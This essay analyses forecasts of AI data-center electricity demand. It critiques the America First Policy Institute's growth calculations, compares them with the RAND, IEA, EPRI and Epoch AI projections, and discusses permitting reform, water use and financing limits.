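The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but not to choose the cleanest option. AFPI argues that such laws delay projects by years without guaranteeing any environmental result, and questions whether they are still useful. If the laws remain, AFPI proposes expanding categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of projects from detailed study, and limiting lawsuits to people who suffer direct harm and took part in the public comment process.

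AFPI argues for restricting lawsuits on the grounds that most fail and that opponents can win simply by causing delay. Many may fail because agencies prepare thorough studies, expecting to end up in court. Some plaintiffs win because an agency broke the law, and a narrower rule on who may sue would also stop some of those cases.

Mahmood went further in a March 2026 article under his own name, proposing that Congress let the president issue "Gold Permits" to a limited number of data centers and energy projects critical to national security. These projects would be presumptively approved under NEPA, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. The argument that NEPA only adds procedure does not apply to the other two laws, which limit pollution. He also wants states to prevent local governments from rejecting qualifying data centers at their discretion, though local governments would keep control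 over matters like building codes and fire inspections.

### How much power the reforms could add

Other RAND researchers have since counted nationwide plans for 151 GW of grid-connected generation and 149 GW behind the meter by 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). After adjusting for unfinished projects, retirements and reliability, they expected about 82 GW of net available capacity, with 33 GW on the grid and 49 GW behind the meter. RAND's 2025 commentary supports the grid figure. According to the commentary, finishing more projects could add 26 GW and bring the net total to about 58 GW, which implies a starting point of 32 GW.

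The location of that capacity matters as much as the amount. Most of the planned grid-connected additions are in Texas, and some other regions could gain little capacity, or even lose some, once plant retirements are counted.

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates what federal reforms could add by 2030:

| Reform | Possible addition | AFPI's position |
|---|---|---|
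| Faster, cheaper interconnection | 65–130 GW | Supports it, with priority for firm plants |
| Backup and on-site generation, demand response | 11–106 GW | Supports on-site plants, doubts demand response |
| Faster permitting | 16–54 GW | Supports much broader exemptions |
| Technology that gets more from existing lines | 0–7 GW or more | Supports it as a secondary, voluntary measure |
| Total | 92–297 GW | |

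Permitting, which Mahmood emphasizes most in his article, accounts for less than a fifth of the total at either end of the range. The biggest gains come from interconnection, including rules that let a new plant take over an old one's connection or share it. AFPI's plan to reuse retired sites would fit well with these rules. Demand response belongs to the group with the widest range, and AFPI's doubts about it could mean missing part of a large potential gain.

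The totals are simple sums of the low and high estimates. RAND warns that the barriers interact, and that faster permits achieve little if a finished plant then waits for a connection. Adding the capacity from the reforms to the 82 GW gives between 174 and 379 GW. Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador use 245 GW to illustrate American AI demand in 2030. The low end would not meet that demand, and even at the high end, AI would have to share the new capacity with factories, electric cars and other growing sources of demand.

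### Water and local opposition

Mahmood wrote his March 2026 article mainly to rebut claims that data centers threaten water supplies. He calculated that all US data centers account for less than 0.5% of the country's freshwater use, based on 200 million to 580 million gallons a day in 2023. Independent research by Guidi and Dominici, which appears in the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), supports the scale of that figure. They estimated that 472 large data centers use 300 billion liters a year, or about 217 million gallons a day, and attributed roughly three quarters of it to generating electricity. The rest cools the data centers, which puts pressure on particular river basins, many of them already short of water. We can't tell from a national percentage whether a particular town has enough water. For Maricopa County, Arizona, Mahmood compares 900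 million gallons a year for data centers with 29 billion for golf courses. This comparison is a good answer for Maricopa, but a small town with one large data center and no golf courses could be in a very different position.

Public opposition to data centers has been growing. In July, *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) listed community acceptance among the industry's main challenges. The same month, *US data center electricity use could more than double by 2030* (Walton, 2026) reported on a Kansas Health Institute study that described a tension between states' economic interests and local worries about health and the environment. Mahmood's proposal to limit local refusals would resolve that tension in the states' favor, and it could provoke more opposition in the towns affected.

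## The 2026 recalculation and how the forecasts have held up

In August 2026, about eighteen months after the RAND projection, Mahmood revisited it with Ellis and Salvador in their electricity report for the America First Policy Institute. They converted the worldwide totals into US ones and calculated a new growth rate from more recent data, projecting 188 GW of US AI power demand by 2028. The original projection, scaled to the United States in the same way, implies about 86 GW for that year.

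### The arithmetic

The American totals, 51 GW in 2027 and 245 GW in 2030, are 75% of the worldwide ones. That percentage is the American share of AI computing in early 2025, which the calculation treats as a share of power and holds constant until 2030. Other sources suggest a smaller share. The Energy Institute, which the AFPI report cites, puts the American share of electricity used by all the world's data centers in 2025 at 39.7%. Epoch AI assumed in a 2025 forecast that the American share of AI capacity was 50%, which would lower the 2030 total to 164 GW.

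Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador based the new growth rate on Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. They took the growth in efficiency, 1.51-fold a year, from Pilz and colleagues. Dividing 3.3 by 1.51 gives growth in power of 2.19-fold a year.

The calculation appears to start from the 11 GW worldwide that the 2025 projection implied for the end of 2024. Three quarters of that is 8.25 GW, and four years of growth at the new rate gives 188 GW. Two more years would bring American AI demand to about 900 GW in 2030, three quarters of the country's total generating capacity. With an 80% load factor, the data centers would draw an average of 720 GW, compared with the average of 477 GW that American power plants produced in 2023.

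Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador call the comparison an "illustrative stress test". Engineers and bank regulators use stress tests to see whether a system would cope with extreme conditions, without predicting that those conditions will occur. The authors write that their scenarios help to bound the planning problem and don't replace official data.

That label is appropriate, because the new curve drops the limit on chip production that lowered the 2025 projection. Under the new curve, data centers worldwide would add 136 GW in 2028, about as much as the earlier projection showed for 2030, and 650 GW in 2030. Adding 650 GW would take more than 190 million chips in one year, even at 1,500 watts each, and the highest estimate that Pilz and colleagues gave for 2030 was 144 million.

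### Two ways of counting operations

Dividing growth in compute by growth in efficiency works only if both rates count the same kind of operation, and here they don't. AI chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less precise, but each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second.

The 3.3-fold growth is measured in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds. The 1.51-fold growth is measured in operations in whichever format is fastest on each machine. When supercomputers moved to chips that supported 8-bit arithmetic, their efficiency on this measure jumped, partly because the operations were simpler. Pilz and colleagues found that efficiency grew 1.34-fold a year when they counted only 16-bit operations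 and 1.26-fold when they counted only 8-bit ones.

OpenAI's growth also suggests that 1.51 is too high. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which means efficiency improved 1.33-fold a year.

With 8-bit operations on both sides of the calculation, power would grow 2.62-fold a year, and American demand would reach nearly 390 GW in 2028. But the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity is an average that includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold. The table applies each combination to the same 8.25 GW at the end of 2024.

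| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in power | US demand in 2028 | US demand in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (average since 2022) | 1.51 (fastest format) | 2.19 | 188 GW | 900 GW |
| 3.3 | 1.26 (8-bit) | 2.62 | 388 GW | 2,660 GW |
| 2.6 (latest year) | 1.26 | 2.06 | 150 GW | 640 GW |
| 2.6 | 1.51 | 1.72 | 73 GW | 215 GW |

The third row uses the same kind of operation throughout and the most recent growth rate. Its result is fairly close to AFPI's because the two problems, an efficiency rate that was too high and a compute rate that was out of date, nearly cancel out. The range in the last column is a good reason not to rely on any of these figures for 2030.

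### What the rival forecasts count

Other forecasts are mostly lower, but they cover different things. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, described over 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030 as plausible, with over 50 GW of it in the United States. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. The US Energy Department reviewed major projections of how much demand all American data centers would add. The consulting firm Bain put worldwide AI demand at 200 GW. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) extends the recent trend for American AI data centers to the end of the decade. The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts the energy use of all the world's data centers, most recently in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026.

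| Forecast | Date | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Early 2025 | AI data centers, world, capacity | 327 GW in 2030 |
| America First Policy Institute, 75% share | August 2026 | AI data centers, US, capacity | 245 GW in 2030 |
| America First Policy Institute, new growth rate | August 2026 | AI data centers, US, capacity | 188 GW in 2028 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | AI data centers, capacity | Over 100 GW worldwide and over 50 GW in the US by 2030 |
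| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | Largest single training run | 4–16 GW by 2030 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | AI sector, US, capacity | At least 50 GW by 2028 |
| US Energy Department | 2025 | Demand added by all US data centers | 35–108 GW by 2030 |
| Bain | 2025 | AI, world | 200 GW by 2030 |
| Ostrovsky | July 2026 | AI data centers, US | 100 GW by the end of the decade |
| IEA | November 2026 | All data centers, world, energy in a year | About 1,000 TWh in 2030 |

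The IEA's 1,000 TWh is equivalent to an average draw of 114 GW, about a third of RAND's 327 GW. Some of that gap comes from comparing average draw with capacity. According to Epoch AI, the average draw of AI data centers is typically 60% to 80% of their capacity. At 70%, RAND's 327 GW of capacity would draw an average of 229 GW.

But the IEA's figure also includes data centers that have nothing to do with AI. The agency expects AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase from 2025, when all data centers used about 485 TWh. Their share of the increase comes to 44 GW of average draw. Adding 15 to 21 GW for AI data centers already running in 2025 gives roughly 60 to 65 GW. Comparing only AI data centers therefore widens the gap, since 229 GW is at least three and a half times that amount.

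The rest is disagreement, partly because RAND and the IEA answer different questions. RAND calculated how much power the chips would need if factories kept expanding. The IEA forecasts what will happen under governments' stated policies, allowing for delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

Analysts also disagree about how much electricity data centers use now. The Energy Institute puts American data centers' consumption in 2025 at 312.6 TWh. If that is 39.7% of the world total, the total was 787 TWh. The IEA's global figure for the same year is about 300 TWh lower, a difference of 34 GW in average draw.

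Differences in definition don't explain the gap with the Energy Department's range either. American AI data centers already needed about 8 GW in 2024, so AFPI's 245 GW implies an addition of about 237 GW, more than twice the top of the department's range. That range covers growth in all kinds of data centers, so the AI portion is even smaller. The department assumed 50 GW in its own study of whether the grid will have enough power plants.

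However, the research firm Rhodium Group notes that newer estimates of data center demand tend to exceed older ones, and that EPRI raised its 2030 figure by 55% to 65% from its 2024 estimates. Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW, published by Epoch AI, is twice the minimum that Epoch AI and EPRI considered plausible for the United States a year earlier, but still well under half of 245 GW.

### Growth since the 2025 projection

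The RAND projection put AI data centers at 21 GW worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of that year would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and everything else. With the overhead factors that Pilz and colleagues used, the same chips would need about 27 GW. Some of the chips sold had probably not been installed yet. The RAND figure was about right, and more likely too low than too high.

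A smooth path from 21 GW to the 68 GW projected for 2027 reaches about 38 GW at the end of 2026. By late November, Epoch AI had identified 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. In September, the 86 sites it then tracked held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the 99 sites have about half of the compute and a similar share of the power, the world total is around 40 GW. This rough estimate is close to the projected path. The total would then have to grow by 70% in 2027 to reach 68 GW.

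Chip sales have been growing fast enough to match RAND's totals. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing that by an annual efficiency gain of 1.26 to 1.51 gives growth of about 66% to 98% a year in the power those additions need. Growth of 68% a year was enough to reproduce RAND's totals. Epoch AI sees signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

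Single sites have also grown quickly. RAND expected that a training run could need 1 GW in one location by 2028. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, first, with 1,037 MW of computing hardware. Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had 946 MW. Epoch AI's later data put Colossus 2 ahead at 1,246 MW. These figures leave out cooling, so the sites' total demand is higher. They are also uncertain, since about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

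A gigawatt campus does not necessarily mean a gigawatt training run, however, because a company can run many jobs on one campus at once or divide it among several customers. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had ten times the computing performance the largest training runs required. If that ratio still holds, a run at Colossus 2 might use only about 125 MW.

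The 2028 forecast is still plausible. When Epoch AI and EPRI published it in August 2025, the largest training runs drew more than 100 MW, and they expected that power to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. Three years of that growth gives 1.1 to 2.4 GW in 2028.

The 8 GW expected for 2030 would be much harder to supply in one place. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would exceed 4 GW by then. Companies could still start larger projects, but they have less than four years to build them. An 8 GW run in 2030 would probably be spread over several campuses.

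### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics argue that there won't be enough chips. London Economics International (2025), a consulting firm, found that projections of American data center demand exceeded what the world's chip manufacturers could supply, given demand from other countries. It was criticizing forecasts of electricity demand, which often draw on customers' plans. The criticism largely supports RAND's method, which started from chip production. It is also a strong argument against extending the 2026 growth rate to 2030, which would require more chips than the highest production estimate allows.

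London Economics also points out that developers have reason to request grid connections in several places for a single data center. Writing for AFPI, Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador likewise say that utilities often receive multiple requests for the same project, and they want grid operators to downgrade or remove projects that lack firm financial commitments. Duplicate requests can inflate utilities' forecasts, including some that AFPI cites as evidence of rising demand, but not estimates based on chip sales, because a company buys each chip only once.

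Forecasters have badly overestimated computers' electricity use before. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills suggested in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of American electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, spent years rebutting such claims. In 2023, data centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet now say that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor, though they consider AI's electricity use easier to analyze than its wider economic effects.

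The best reply to Koomey is that chip sales have confirmed the early part of the projection. Huber and Mills overestimated how much electricity computers were already using, so their forecast was wrong from the start. The 2025 projection began from a reasonable baseline and has matched two years of growth. That gives some confidence in the 2027 figure and much less in the 2030 figure, when most of the projected capacity would be newly built.

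Money may be a more serious obstacle than chips. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion for about 0.3 GW, or roughly $22 billion per gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost and power of leading systems had grown at nearly the same rate, so the price per gigawatt had hardly changed. At that price, the 134 GW that the RAND projection implies for 2030 alone would require about $3 trillion of hardware, not including buildings or power plants.

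Investors have become more doubtful that companies can keep increasing their spending. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Reuters reported worries about financing and the returns on AI investment. The largest cloud companies are also less able to pay for expansion themselves. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, before shares fell, it concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

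Demand for computing had not weakened by autumn. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Data centers due to open in 2027 are already under construction, and their owners would lose money by leaving them half built. A long fall in share prices would do more damage to projects planned for 2029 and 2030, which companies can still cancel cheaply.

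### Straight lines on graphs

Mahmood defended extrapolation in his testimony to a House committee on April 16, 2026. He argued that the government could have anticipated the energy bottleneck as early as 2022, when, he said, a small research group "drew straight lines on graphs" and correctly foresaw that AI's need for energy would grow rapidly. His other examples of foresight included 2020 research showing that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. He wanted Congress to fund small expert offices that could spot such trends early.

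Mahmood cites *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues, for the energy prediction. The paper measured the compute used to train AI models, and Mahmood's own AFPI report describes it as finding that compute for the largest models doubled roughly every ten months. To estimate electricity demand from that trend, a reader in 2022 would have needed estimates of chip efficiency, the length of training runs and how much computing companies did besides training.

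A forecast that assumed training compute would keep doubling every ten months would have correctly predicted rapid growth in power demand but underestimated it. That doubling time means compute grows 2.3-fold a year. Dividing by an annual efficiency gain of 1.34 gives 1.7-fold annual growth in power if training runs get no longer. The power for the largest runs actually grew about 2.2-fold a year. Compute growth had also sped up, and Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador report that training compute has doubled about every five months since 2022. Over four years, that rate gives nearly 800-fold growth, compared with 28-fold at the earlier rate.

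Extrapolation can also produce forecasts that are too high. In 2023, the computing capacity that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would have grown 36-fold over the next two years, but it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about sixfold over two years.
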